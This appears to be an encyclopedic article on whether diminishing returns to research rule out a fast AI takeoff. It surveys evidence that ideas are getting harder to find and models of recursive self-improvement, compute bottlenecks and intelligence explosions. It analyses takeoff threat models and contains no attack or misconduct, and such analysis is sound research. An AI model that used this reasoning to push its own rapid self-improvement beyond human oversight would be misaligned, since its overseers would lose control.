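# The law of diminishing returns in debates about AI takeoff

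## What the law says, and the evidence that ideas are getting harder to find

The law of diminishing returns is the economic principle that when a producer keeps adding more of one input while the other inputs and the technology stay fixed, each extra unit eventually adds less output than the one before it. Economists call the output gained from one more unit the marginal return. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), people cite the law as a reason to doubt that machines could become far more capable in a short time. People also cite it in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited money and time, as a reason to support causes that few others support.

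### One field, four workers

The law began as an observation about farming. In the 1760s the French administrator Anne-Robert-Jacques Turgot argued that spending more on the same land raises the harvest by growing amounts at first and by shrinking amounts later. In 1815 the English economists Thomas Malthus and David Ricardo used the idea to explain rent. As the population grows, farmers have to use poorer land and work the good land harder, so each extra sack of grain takes more labour, and the owners of the best land can charge higher rent.

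Take a field of fixed size, worked with a fixed set of tools:

| Workers | Total harvest (sacks) | Marginal return (sacks) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 18 | 8 |
| 3 | 24 | 6 |
| 4 | 28 | 4 |

Each added worker still increases the harvest, but by less than the one before. If a fifth worker got in the way and the harvest dropped to 27 sacks, the marginal return would be negative, at −1 sack. The law does not imply that returns ever become negative.

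The law depends on both conditions. If the farmer gets a second field just like the first, two workers on each field bring in 36 sacks in total, compared with 28 from four workers on one field. If the farmer instead buys tools that double every harvest, the marginal returns become 20, 16, 12 and 8. They still fall, but the fourth worker now adds as much as the second did with the old tools. So if the tools keep improving, a farm can get more out of each worker for centuries, even though the law holds at every moment.

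Popular versions of the law tend to leave out these conditions. Parrish, Beaubien and Leizrowice (2024), in *The Great Mental Models, Volume 3*, include it among about two dozen concepts from systems thinking and mathematics that they recommend for everyday decisions. In the summary from the publisher, Penguin Random House, inputs to a "system" lead to more output up to a point, after which "each further unit of input will lead to a decreasing amount of output". This is correct if it means a decreasing extra amount, but "up to a point" suggests that the total stops growing there, which never happens in the field example above. The word "system" also makes the law much broader. Shortform's *What Are Diminishing Returns?*, an excerpt from a guide to the book, applies it to reading every book on a new subject and to horror films that come to seem trite, though in the case of horror films it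 is hard to say which inputs stay fixed.

### Four claims under one name

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good pointed out that designing machines is itself an intellectual task. A machine that surpassed people at every such task could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". The present-day worry is a fast takeoff: a rise from roughly human-level AI to far more capable AI within months or less, where most technologies would need years or decades. A common short answer is that returns diminish. People who give that answer may have any of four claims in mind:

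- Adding one input while the others stay fixed yields less and less. This is the law proper. A laboratory that hires programmers and buys no computers will run into it.
- Later ideas are harder to find than earlier ones, because researchers found the easy ones first. Economists call this the fishing-out effect and write its strength as β.
- Researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another. This is the stepping-on-toes effect, written λ. If λ is 1, twice the researchers produce twice the ideas, and if λ is below 1 they produce less than twice.
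- Extra intelligence achieves less and less, because some problems yield only to time, experiment or luck.

One of these can be true without the others. If a laboratory doubles its staff overnight and gets only 50% more ideas, fishing-out cannot be the reason, because the stock of remaining ideas is the same as it was yesterday. The new staff must be short of equipment or repeating each other's work. If progress slows over twenty years while staff and equipment stay constant, crowding cannot be the reason, and fishing-out is the likely one. The claim about intelligence is a separate question, and data on human researchers bear on it only indirectly, but they provide plenty of evidence about fishing-out.

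### How Bloom and colleagues measured research productivity

Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, set out to test an assumption in many theories of economic growth: that a constant number of researchers can keep a technology growing at a constant percentage rate. They split growth into two factors:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × effective number of researchers

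Research productivity is the growth rate divided by the number of researchers. If the assumption is right, productivity should stay constant over the decades.

Bloom and colleagues estimate the number of researchers from what firms report spending on research and development (R&D), some of which goes on equipment. They divide this spending by the average income of American men with at least four years of college. The result, which they call the effective number of researchers, is how many the budget could have hired. Dividing by income also roughly adjusts for talent. If a firm runs out of brilliant people and hires weaker ones at half the pay, each weaker hire counts as half a researcher.

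Their best-known case is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. This growth, about 35% a year, held steady from 1971 to 2014, while the effective number of researchers at the main chip firms and their equipment suppliers rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The exact factor depends on which R&D spending is counted. It is 8 under a narrow count, which weights each firm's R&D by the share of its patents that concern semiconductors, and 26 under a broad one. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) kept the figure of 18 in the final version.

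The other cases mostly point the same way:

| Case | Period | Rise in research effort | Fall in research productivity | Average change per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18× | 18× | −6.8% |
| Corn yields | 1969–2009 | 23× | 52× | −9.9% |
| Soybean yields | 1969–2009 | 23× | 19× | −7.3% |
| Wheat yields | 1969–2009 | 6× | 12× | −6.1% |
| Cotton yields | 1969–2009 | 11× | 4× | −3.4% |
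| New drugs approved in the US | 1970–2014 | 9× | 5× | −3.5% |
| Heart disease, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24× | 25× | −7.2% |
| Whole US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23× | 41× | −5.1% |

The crop rows cover only research on better seed. When Bloom and colleagues add research on pesticides and other crop protection, the declines in research productivity shrink, and for cotton the decline becomes a rise of 1.3% a year. The productivity of cancer research rose from 1975 to the mid-1980s and then fell steeply. In 1985, each published clinical trial was associated with more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people, but by 2006 the figure was just over one.

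For the whole economy, the output is growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital do not explain. Nearly all of the 41-fold fall comes from the 23-fold rise in effort; slower growth accounts for less than a factor of two. The economy-wide fall is also evidence against the view that new technologies, such as steam, then electricity, then semiconductors, make up for diminishing returns within each one. If they did, the economy-wide figure should have stayed steady even as each technology's figure fell.

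Case studies might be unrepresentative, so Bloom and colleagues also looked at publicly traded firms, using sales growth as a stand-in for innovation. Among 469 firms they could follow across three decades, research productivity fell about ninefold on average and rose in only 12%. The economist Matt Clancy covers later work with similar results in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, including a replication for firms in Germany and China. He also reports a 2020 thesis by Besiroglu on machine learning, which found that the number of people publishing in computer vision had grown about tenfold while progress on the standard tests had not sped up.

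All of these technologies kept improving. Chip density followed Moore's law for four decades and crop yields roughly doubled, because firms and governments added researchers about as fast as each one's contribution shrank. By the economy-wide estimate, the United States has to double its research effort every 13 years to maintain its growth rate. The evidence therefore shows that progress requires more and more research effort, and whether it slows depends on whether that effort can keep growing.

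### How steep the decline is

A fast fall in research productivity can mean that ideas are running out quickly, or that researchers are getting through them quickly. To tell these apart, Bloom and colleagues use a model in which research productivity depends on how far the technology has already come:

growth rate of A = α × A^(−β) × S

Here A is the level of the technology, S is the effective number of researchers and α is a constant. The exponent β measures the fishing-out effect. For chips, research productivity fell by about 7% a year while density grew by 35% a year, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, research productivity fell by about 5% a year while the economy's productivity grew by about 1.5% a year, and a fuller calculation gives a β of 3.4.

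Doubling the density of chips lowers research productivity by about 13% (β = 0.2), while doubling the productivity of the economy cuts it more than tenfold (β = 3.4). Semiconductors are the most famous example of ideas getting harder to find, but their research productivity falls less per doubling than in any other case for which Bloom and colleagues report a clear decline. It fell fast because chip density doubled more than twenty times.

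These estimates assume that λ is 1, meaning that researchers don't duplicate each other's work. Bloom and colleagues defend this partly by arguing that nobody agrees on the right value, and they check their results with λ at 3/4. At that value, an 18-fold rise in researchers counts as only about a ninefold rise in useful effort, and research productivity for chips also falls ninefold. Productivity still declines, but part of what looks like ideas getting harder to find may be duplicated work, and the totals alone cannot show how much.

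### Is exponential growth a fair baseline?

Economists still dispute the result. *Generative Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Research* (2026) lists several reasons, including that ideas are becoming cheaper to produce and that the measurements are flawed. The oldest objection is to the baseline, because Bloom and colleagues count a constant percentage gain as a constant flow of ideas. A commentator in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read* series found this "rather odd". After 25 doublings, a chip is about 32 million times as dense as in the early 1970s, and the next doubling adds another 32 million times the original density. There is no obvious reason to expect that step to take no more people than the first one did.

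Clancy illustrates the same worry with a cookbook. If ten cooks invent ten recipes a year, the cookbook grows by 100% when it holds ten recipes and by 10% when it holds a hundred, even though inventing a recipe has become no harder. An OECD essay describes a similar dispute over crop yields, where a steady absolute gain appears as a falling growth rate.

Bloom and colleagues concede that a more accurate title might have been "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" But they point out that the growth theories they are testing do predict a constant growth rate. What's New Under the Sun explains that today's researcher has better computers and more knowledge to draw on, and in those theories the better tools make up for the larger step needed to keep growth at the same rate.

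The value of β also shows how much the baseline matters in each case. Multiplying both sides of the formula by A gives the absolute gain per researcher, α × A^(1−β). When β equals 1, that gain is constant, as with the cooks. For chips, β is far below 1, so each researcher now adds many more transistors than a predecessor did in 1971, and ideas are getting "harder" to find only in percentage terms. For corn, the estimate of β is 7.2 on the narrow count. Corn yields only about doubled, so measuring gains in bushels instead of percentages shrinks the 52-fold decline by a factor of only about two. The medical cases never relied on percentages, since Bloom and colleagues counted drugs approved and years of life saved.

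### Doubts about the proxies

Another objection is that the researchers being counted were working on something else. Plant breeders also try to make crops resist drought, and chip engineers also try to save power. Clancy accepts this and asks how large the shift toward other goals would have to be if research were still as productive as ever. The share of corn research aimed at yield would have to have fallen by 83–95%, and the share of semiconductor research aimed at packing in transistors would have to have fallen from 100% to about 5%. Some shift is plausible, but one that large is unlikely.

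On the blog Nintil, José Luis Ricón reworked the chip data to test whether the result depends on the choice of firms. Intel dominates the spending, and its R&D rose 6.7-fold between 1996 and 2015 while its rival AMD's rose 2.4-fold, so the result might only reflect Intel getting worse at research. Ricón therefore kept only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the makers of chip equipment, which excludes chip design. Their effective research effort still rose about eightfold from 1995 to 2015, whether he adjusted for wages or for consumer prices. This is faster growth than the original 18-fold rise over 43 years.

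### Are markets the problem?

A more serious challenge came from *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), a paper built on census records and first released in 2025. Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues object that Bloom and colleagues infer ideas from growth instead of observing them, so anything else that slows growth looks like a shortage of ideas. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* illustrates the problem with seed breeding. If breeders produce better seed every year but farmers are slow to buy it, yields stall and measured research productivity falls, even though the breeders are as inventive as ever.

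Fort and colleagues instead count patents, matched to the records of US firms from 1977 onwards. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. "Breakthrough" patents, whose text differs from earlier patents and resembles later ones, surged with the personal computer and the internet, then fell back but ended above their initial level. When a firm raised its R&D by 10%, it got about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.6% more in the 2010s. The link from a firm's patents to its growth did not weaken either. But from the early 2000s, the growth of patenting firms in general declined, however much each of them patented. Fort and colleagues suspect that ideas now spread less easily from one firm to another, while the Asterisk essay attributes the decline to markets in which weaker firms keep their share at the expense of better ones.

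Patents are an imperfect measure of ideas, since firms keep some inventions secret, possibly including the most important ones. Counting patents also brings back the baseline problem, because a constant number of new patents each year is a shrinking percentage of a growing stock. Fort and colleagues could therefore be right about patents per dollar while Bloom and colleagues are right about percentage growth. Fort and colleagues admit that their firm-level estimates do not guarantee faster growth in the stock of ideas, though they also find that the economy-wide stock of patents grew at a rising rate. Their study is evidence against fishing-out but not against the law of diminishing returns itself, since 10% more R&D spending still yields only 4.6% more patents. At that rate, a firm that doubles its R&D budget gets roughly 40% more patents.

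How strongly these numbers count against a fast takeoff depends more on the choice of case than on the headline result. The economy-wide figure, with β above 3, counts against it, but sluggish markets could most easily have distorted that figure. There is little reason to doubt the chip figure on those grounds, because transistor counts do not depend much on which firm wins market share. However, the chip figure implies a β of only 0.2, and chips are the closest thing to AI in the table.

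## Can self-improving AI outrun diminishing returns to research?

The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, turns the evidence on research productivity into an argument about AI. His target is the hypothesis that AI systems able to improve themselves would become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, at an accelerating rate. That is a stronger claim than a fast takeoff, but people use the same argument against both:

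1. Research gets harder as a field advances.
2. AI research is no exception.
3. Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better AI systems that then help to build the next, is a form of AI research.
4. So self-improvement will get harder too, and progress will slow.

### The missing step

For the first premise, Thorstad cites drug development, where a billion dollars of research yielded more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. For the second, he cites Moore's law and the 18-fold fall in research productivity behind it. He grants that AI researchers would cope better than humans with a growing stock of knowledge. But he calls fishing-out, the tendency for easy discoveries to be made first, "a feature of problems, not agents", so it would affect AI researchers too. Even a mild decline in research productivity adds up over many rounds of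 self-improvement.

Progress can speed up even if all of this is true. The premises cover only research productivity, but the pace of a technology also depends on how much research people or machines do. Thorstad acknowledges in a footnote that diminishing research productivity is a claim about what a fixed research input yields, not about how much input AI systems supply. To reach the conclusion, he would also have to show that the input grows too slowly to compensate for falling productivity.

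In the fields that Bloom and colleagues studied, improving the technology did little to increase the number of researchers. Firms and governments still had to hire each corn breeder, however good the corn became. Better AI software can itself provide more AI researchers. If a new version does the same work with half the computation, the same computers can run twice as many copies. Older technologies also contributed to their own improvement, but less strongly, because they could do less of the research. For example, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) note in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that better chips power better tools for designing chips.

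A toy model in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a report by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, shows how growth in the number of AI researchers competes with diminishing returns. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double the software's efficiency, so after two months the same hardware runs two AI researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last (2, then 6, then 18), the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only one and a half times as many, the doublings take 2 months, 1.5 months and just over 1 month, and efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months. Ideas get harder to find in both cases, but in the second the number of researchers grows faster than the number of papers needed for each doubling.

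### The condition for acceleration

Adding the stepping-on-toes effect, λ, to the formula that Bloom and colleagues used gives:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software, dA/dt is the speed at which it improves, and E is research effort. (The formula leaves out a constant, which does not affect the result.) Chan and colleagues then assume full automation, meaning that AI systems do all the research, on a fixed stock of hardware. If A measures how efficiently the software runs, doubling A doubles the number of AI researchers, so E = kA for some constant k. Substituting this gives:

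dA/dt = c × A^(1+λ−β), where c = k^λ

Dividing by A gives the growth rate, c × A^(λ−β), which rises as the software improves if λ is larger than β. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, though the software never stops improving. The ratio λ/β is called the returns to research effort, r, so the growth rate rises only when r is above 1. Forethought and others call such an acceleration, when it comes from better software alone, a software intelligence explosion.

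Notation varies, and *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses r for the whole exponent, 1+λ−β. The threshold is 1 either way, but other values differ. For example, with λ = 1 and β = 0.2, λ/β is 5 and Ord's r is 1.8.

In this model, assuming that research effort and results grow in proportion amounts to assuming r = 1, where the two forces cancel exactly and growth stays exponential. Even if that seems a natural default, it is as specific a claim as an r of 0.7 or 1.4 and needs just as much evidence, because fishing-out (β) and duplication (λ) are separate effects and nothing forces the two numbers to be equal. Forethought suggests that progress might stay near that exponential path anyway if people held AI research back whenever it sped up and freed it again whenever it slowed, much as governments imposed and lifted Covid restrictions.

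### Chips pass the test

When a technology grows at a steady rate, r equals that rate divided by the growth rate of research effort. Chip density grew by about 35% a year while research effort grew by 6.8%, so r is about 5. That is well above 1, the threshold for self-improvement to accelerate, even though chips are the standard example of ideas getting harder to find. Chip progress did not explode because denser chips did not increase the number of people designing them.

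In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined what would happen if AI systems took over the work behind Moore's law. In his model, as Ord retells it, each doubling of computing speed doubles the speed of these AI researchers. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, then six months, and computing speed reaches infinity after four years. Solomonoff left out fishing-out, the tendency of new ideas to get harder to find as the easier ones are used up. Adding it at the strength measured for chips (β = 0.2, with λ = 1) makes each doubling take 57% as long as the last instead of 50%, so computing speed reaches infinity after about 4.7 years instead of 4.

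For the whole economy, β is above 3, which implies an r of about 0.3, so growth would slow even if the number of researchers rose in step with productivity. The chip figure is somewhat too high as a guide to AI software because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom and colleagues counted spending on equipment as well as on people, and r is lower when only the labour grows. Still, Thorstad's main evidence that AI is no exception comes from an industry where r was far above 1.

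### How fast, and for how long?

For AI itself, Chan and colleagues use λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.39. Each doubling of software quality then multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 76% as long. They assume the first doubling takes 4.5 months, roughly the current pace. Progress would then be ten times as fast as today after about 17 months.

A λ of 1.40 is odd, however. It means that doubling the number of researchers would more than double their output, the opposite of the stepping-on-toes effect. Lowering λ while keeping r the same delays the acceleration:

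| λ (r fixed at 1.39) | Length of each doubling, relative to the last | Time to tenfold speed | Software improvement by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 76% | 17 months | about 370× |
| 1 | 82% | 23 months | about 3,900× |
| 0.5 | 91% | 44 months | about 15 million× |

So r determines whether growth accelerates, but duplicated work strongly affects when it does and how much the software must be able to improve. A 370-fold gain on fixed hardware is more plausible than a 15-million-fold gain.

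Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. With r = 0.7 and λ = 1, diminishing returns make each doubling take about 1.35 times as long as the last. Forethought starts this case from a doubling time of one month because it expects full automation to bring a large one-off jump in research effort. The next four doublings take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, so software improves about 30-fold in just under a year, and policymakers would have only months to react.

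### What the data on AI show

Chan and colleagues take their values of r from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who estimated it in 2025 for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. Ho and Whitfill measured research effort using publication records, and results using estimates of how quickly the computing power needed for a given performance had fallen. Their central estimates of r run from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90% intervals are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models. The first two include values below 1, at which progress would slow.

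The publication counts are an unreliable measure of research effort because language models borrowed important ideas from computer vision. Counting only language papers misses some of that effort, while counting all computer vision papers includes much irrelevant work. Ho and Whitfill instead used the growth of staff and computing power at OpenAI from 2022 to 2025, which implied an r just under 1. They concluded that more analysis of historical data would settle little and called for experiments, such as giving research teams randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing how much they discover.

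Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, ask whether the loop is already strong enough to sustain accelerating progress while people still do much of the research. Their more general condition is that r, multiplied by the percentage rise in research effort from a 1% improvement in software, must be above 1. They put r at about 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate that progress would sustain its own acceleration if each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a measure of AI capability that combines many benchmarks into one score, raised research effort by about 15%.

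The actual figure appears to be lower. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was released in February 2025, when AI did not clearly make engineers more productive. In 2026, Anthropic staff estimated that AI had made them four times as productive. That works out to about 9% a point. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold estimate is very likely too high, but they also think the gain per point is rising. The threshold is also uncertain, and would be 11% if r were 1.39 instead of 1. In a note published by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, two of the economists write that they cannot rule out "an extended and rapid acceleration in capabilities".

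### Computing power for experiments

The derivation assumed that research effort grows in proportion to the number of AI researchers. But researchers need computing power to test their ideas, and in this scenario computing power is fixed. Ho and Whitfill estimated from OpenAI's budget that computing power accounts for about two thirds of the research input. In a standard economic model, doubling the number of AI researchers then raises research effort by only 26% (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). This divides r by three, so estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 become 0.4 to 0.6, well below the threshold.

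Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), also by Davidson, objects that researchers need experiments, not computing power itself. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same hardware can run twice as many experiments. If researchers and experiments both double when A doubles, research effort grows in proportion to A, and r returns to its original value.

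That reply works only if small experiments remain informative. Whitfill and Cheryl Wu analysed data from AI companies in 2025. Chan and colleagues report that the results suggest a software intelligence explosion is impossible if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software doesn't help in that case, because companies use the gain to train more capable systems, and experiments have to grow to match. Davidson answers that training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of computing power over the past decade, so researchers could run fewer and fewer experiments near the largest scale, yet algorithms kept improving. OpenAI also predicted some properties of GPT-4 from runs that used less than a thousandth of the computing power. This evidence casts doubt on a strict requirement for large experiments, but it comes from a period when the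 total supply of computing power was growing.

If computing power is a true bottleneck, there is a ceiling on the speed of progress however many AI researchers there are. Davidson calculates it with a formula that economists use for factories:

Y = [½K^ρ + ½L^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Y is the speed of progress, K is computing power, L is research labour, and today's level of each is 1. The parameter ρ measures how well labour can replace computing power. If ρ is negative, L^ρ shrinks towards zero as labour grows, so Y approaches a limit. With ρ = −0.4, a value from American manufacturing, the limit is about 6 times today's speed. With ρ = −0.2, it is 32 times.

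Davidson thinks that ρ for AI research lies between −0.2 and 0. He bases this on judgement rather than measurement, mostly because a limit below 10 seems implausible to him given everything that unlimited expert labour could do, from designing better experiments to stopping unpromising ones early. He gives a 10–40% chance that software alone could deliver the equivalent of 100,000 times more training computation within a year. Even at the lower ceiling of six times today's pace, software would double in about three weeks, until fishing-out slowed it.

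### Algorithms that need scale

Some algorithms help only when computing power is plentiful, which can make past progress a poor guide to progress on fixed hardware. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates this with invented numbers. A new design might make training 1.1 times as efficient at a small scale and 4 times as efficient at a much larger one. Someone who measures the gain after the scale-up credits researchers with a fourfold improvement, which inflates r because most of that gain would not have occurred on fixed hardware.

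Davidson expects the error to be small, because he thinks companies compare each year's algorithms with fairly recent ones, and computing power grows only a few-fold in that time. In another invented example, holding computing power fixed cuts a year's gain from about 3 times to 2.5 times, which would lower r by roughly a fifth. After a correction of that size, the central estimate for language models would stay above 1, but the lowest of the three estimates, 1.2, would fall below 1. Cunningham and colleagues take the problem more seriously and describe an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no gains until computing power increases. Companies could settle the question by testing their new algorithms at last year's scale.

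### Work that machines cannot do or cannot share

Thorstad separately argues that bottlenecks can limit how much a process speeds up. If nine tenths of a process can speed up and one tenth can't, the whole can become at most ten times as fast. Assuming full automation means assuming that no such bottleneck remains. According to Anthropic figures cited by Chan and colleagues, AI did 26% of the company's research and development work in August 2026 with only broad human oversight, up from 1% in March. If that 26% took no time at all and the rest took as long as before, the whole would go only 35% faster.

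The limit moves as automation spreads, though. Davidson, Basil Halperin, Thomas Houlden and Anton Korinek (2026) modelled automation in both software and hardware research and, according to Chan and colleagues, found that hard-to-automate tasks need not prevent explosive growth if automation advances quickly enough. No one has good data on which tasks will stay hard to automate.

Even if AI did all the research, some problems could only be solved after others. The formula for dA/dt leaves this out, so it gives the absurd result that infinitely many researchers would make infinite progress instantly. The economist Philip Trammell argues that limits on parallel work could delay an explosion even after research is fully automated. Economists have tested formulas of this kind on inputs that grow by a few percent a year, so there is little reason to trust them when the number of researchers grows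 a hundredfold in a few months.

### A minimum time per cycle

Training a leading model can take three months or more, and the new model cannot help with research until training is finished. Ord therefore treats self-improvement as a series of separate cycles. If every cycle takes at least some minimum time, only finitely many fit before any given date. Each adds a finite gain, so whatever the value of r, software cannot become infinitely good by that date as it could in the earlier models.

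Growth can still be very fast. Suppose that every cycle takes 4.5 months, that the first doubles the quality of the software, and that each cycle's gain is proportional to current quality raised to the power 1.39 (1+λ−β, from Chan and colleagues). Starting from 1, quality rises to 2, 4.6, 13, 48 and 268, so software improves 268-fold in under two years, compared with 32-fold if each cycle merely doubled it. Cycles may also get shorter. In an example from Forethought, a company could use a 30-fold gain in training efficiency to train a model three times as fast with an effective training budget ten times as large.

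### Room for improvement

Every author in this debate expects r to fall below 1 eventually, because better software can only get so much performance out of fixed hardware. Thorstad's best point is that growth may slow long before the results become dramatic. He cites a 1960 paper that fitted an accelerating curve to world population and predicted an infinite population by 2026. The curve matched past data well, but birth rates later fell. He also criticises the philosopher David Chalmers for supporting the idea of an intelligence explosion with a single example from the early days of computing, when many easy discoveries remained. The same criticism applies, more weakly, to estimates of r based on roughly the past decade of AI research.

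Reaching tenfold speed would require r to stay above 1 while software improved several hundred-fold, or several thousand-fold if λ is 1. Forethought argues that there is room for large gains, because the first AI systems able to automate AI research will probably take orders of magnitude more computation to train than a human brain uses while growing up. The brain shows that far more efficient learning is physically possible, but it gives little evidence of how hard the necessary discoveries would be, which is what β measures.

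## Does greater intelligence bring diminishing returns?

In the models behind r, better software lets the same hardware run more AI researchers, each as able as before. Ord calls this an efficiency explosion or a labour explosion, and notes that it leaves out machines becoming more intelligent. Many people who doubt a fast takeoff are thinking of such gains in intelligence, and expect each further step to be worth less than the last. This could mean that extra intelligence achieves less and less in the world, or that it does less and less to produce further intelligence.

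Greater intelligence can bring diminishing returns in other fields without doing so in AI research. Suppose a new drug needs a five-year trial however clever its designers are, while a change to AI software needs only a one-day test. AI could then keep improving AI quickly while patients still waited five years for each drug. Such limits reduce the effects of a fast takeoff but do not slow the takeoff itself.

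### Limits outside the machine

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, gave the best-known account of these limits in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He argued that people should ask about the "marginal returns to intelligence", as economists ask about the returns to land or labour. He noted that experiments on cells and animals take time, and data can be missing. Some systems are too chaotic to predict, laws and habits delay useful inventions, and nobody can break the laws of physics. He expected these obstacles to matter less over time, as AI found ways around some of them.

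Even so, he expected AI to fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years. Diminishing returns in his sense therefore allow roughly a tenfold speed-up. Although he sees diminishing returns, he called in September 2026 for AI companies to slow development together, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) reports.

In January 2018, the computer scientist Ed Felten argued on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy that growth in computing power had already brought diminishing returns. Computing power had grown about ten-billion-fold over several decades, but people were not ten billion times happier or healthier. He compared the improvement in health to a savings account that pays 1% interest.

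But over those decades the number of human scientists grew far more slowly than computing power. The law of diminishing returns describes this situation, in which one input grows while another stays nearly fixed. AI that can do the scientists' work would increase the scarce input too, although clinical trials would still be slow. The past record is therefore a poor guide to such AI's effect on health.

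### If designing machines is like playing chess

Felten's main argument concerns the production of further intelligence. Elo ratings, the standard measure of chess skill, rose in nearly a straight line for computer programs from the 1980s onwards, while computing power and the efficiency of chess algorithms both grew exponentially. Each doubling of the inputs thus bought about the same number of points. If a machine's skill at designing machines also rises only with the logarithm of its intelligence, then

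dI/dt = log I

where I is intelligence. The solution grows roughly like T log T, where T is time, which is barely faster than a straight line. Felten admitted that nobody can know whether machine design works this way, but thought it very plausible.

The equation also assumes that designers of a given skill add the same absolute amount to I every year, which chess does not support. In the chess comparison, I stands for the inputs, computing power and better algorithms, which human designers increased by a roughly constant percentage each year. If greater skill raises that percentage rather than the absolute amount, the right-hand side becomes I × log I. Ord shows that this equation produces a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially.

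The two versions can be compared by starting both at I = 2, using base-2 logarithms, and halving the right-hand side of Ord's equation so that I initially grows at one unit a year in each. After four years, I is about 12 in Felten's version and about 250,000 in Ord's.

The record for chips lies between the two. With the fishing-out effect measured for chips (β = 0.2) and a fixed number of designers, the right-hand side of the growth equation would be I^0.8 × log I. Growth would be much faster than a straight line but eventually slower than an exponential. This leaves out the extra designers that more computing power can run. If their number rises in proportion to I and they don't duplicate each other's work, the right-hand side becomes I^1.8 × log I, and growth accelerates. An intelligence explosion is therefore possible even if each designer's skill rises only with the logarithm of I.

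### The choice of scale

Chess also shows how hard it is to say whether gains are shrinking at all. A lead of d Elo points corresponds to winning odds of 10^(d/400) to 1, if one ignores draws. A lead of 100 points gives odds of 1.78 to 1, or a 64% chance of winning. Suppose a program improves by 400 points three times and then plays its original version:

| Lead in Elo points | Odds of winning | Chance of winning |
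|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 400 | 10 to 1 | 91% |
| 800 | 100 to 1 | 99% |
| 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The three columns describe the same games, but the gains are constant in Elo points, grow tenfold each time in odds, and shrink from 41 to 8 to less than 1 in percentage points. Ord calls the problem of measuring intelligence "extremely thorny", and this difficulty is one reason economists prefer to model efficiency.

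Changing the scale does not affect the order of the programs, the date on which one of them first beats the world champion, or the money and time that each improvement cost. But "linear", "exponential" and "diminishing" describe the shape of a curve, which a different scale can change. It can also make a gradual acceleration disappear.

A sudden change in the speed of progress depends less on the choice of scale. If progress abruptly becomes seven times as fast, any smooth conversion to another scale multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, so the speed still jumps sevenfold at that moment. The ratio between speeds measured further from the break can change.

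Measures of AI have the same problem as Elo. METR's time horizon is the length of the software tasks that an AI system completes 50% of the time, measured by how long they take people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, tasks barely get harder for AI as they get longer for people, so a small gain in ability would greatly increase the time horizon of a system in that range.

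### Did evolution reach a limit?

Another argument for diminishing returns is that the human brain reached about its present size a few hundred thousand years ago and then stopped growing. If greater intelligence had remained useful, natural selection should have continued to favour it.

However, brains face limits that computers do not. A baby's head has to fit through the birth canal, and an adult brain uses about a fifth of the body's resting energy while making up about a fiftieth of its weight. Data centres have no comparable limit on size, and their owners can buy more electricity. Natural selection also favours traits that lead to more surviving children, and a gift for mathematics probably did little to help a hunter-gatherer's family. The halt in brain growth suggests that the drawbacks of a bigger brain came to outweigh its benefits in human bodies. It is weak evidence about whether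 a more intelligent machine would be a better engineer.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave the fullest early reply to arguments of this kind in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). The paper's central quantity is "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much extra thinking ability a mind gains by using its thinking to build better minds. Yudkowsky treated the evolutionary record as evidence against such arguments. Human brains are roughly three to four times the size of chimpanzee brains, and the two lineages separated only several million years ago, a small part of the history of animal brains. At each stage, a somewhat larger brain had to bring enough benefit to outweigh the extra food it needed and the more dangerous births it caused. He concluded that returns cannot have collapsed at any stage, and that the most recent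 growth in brain size led to science and cities.

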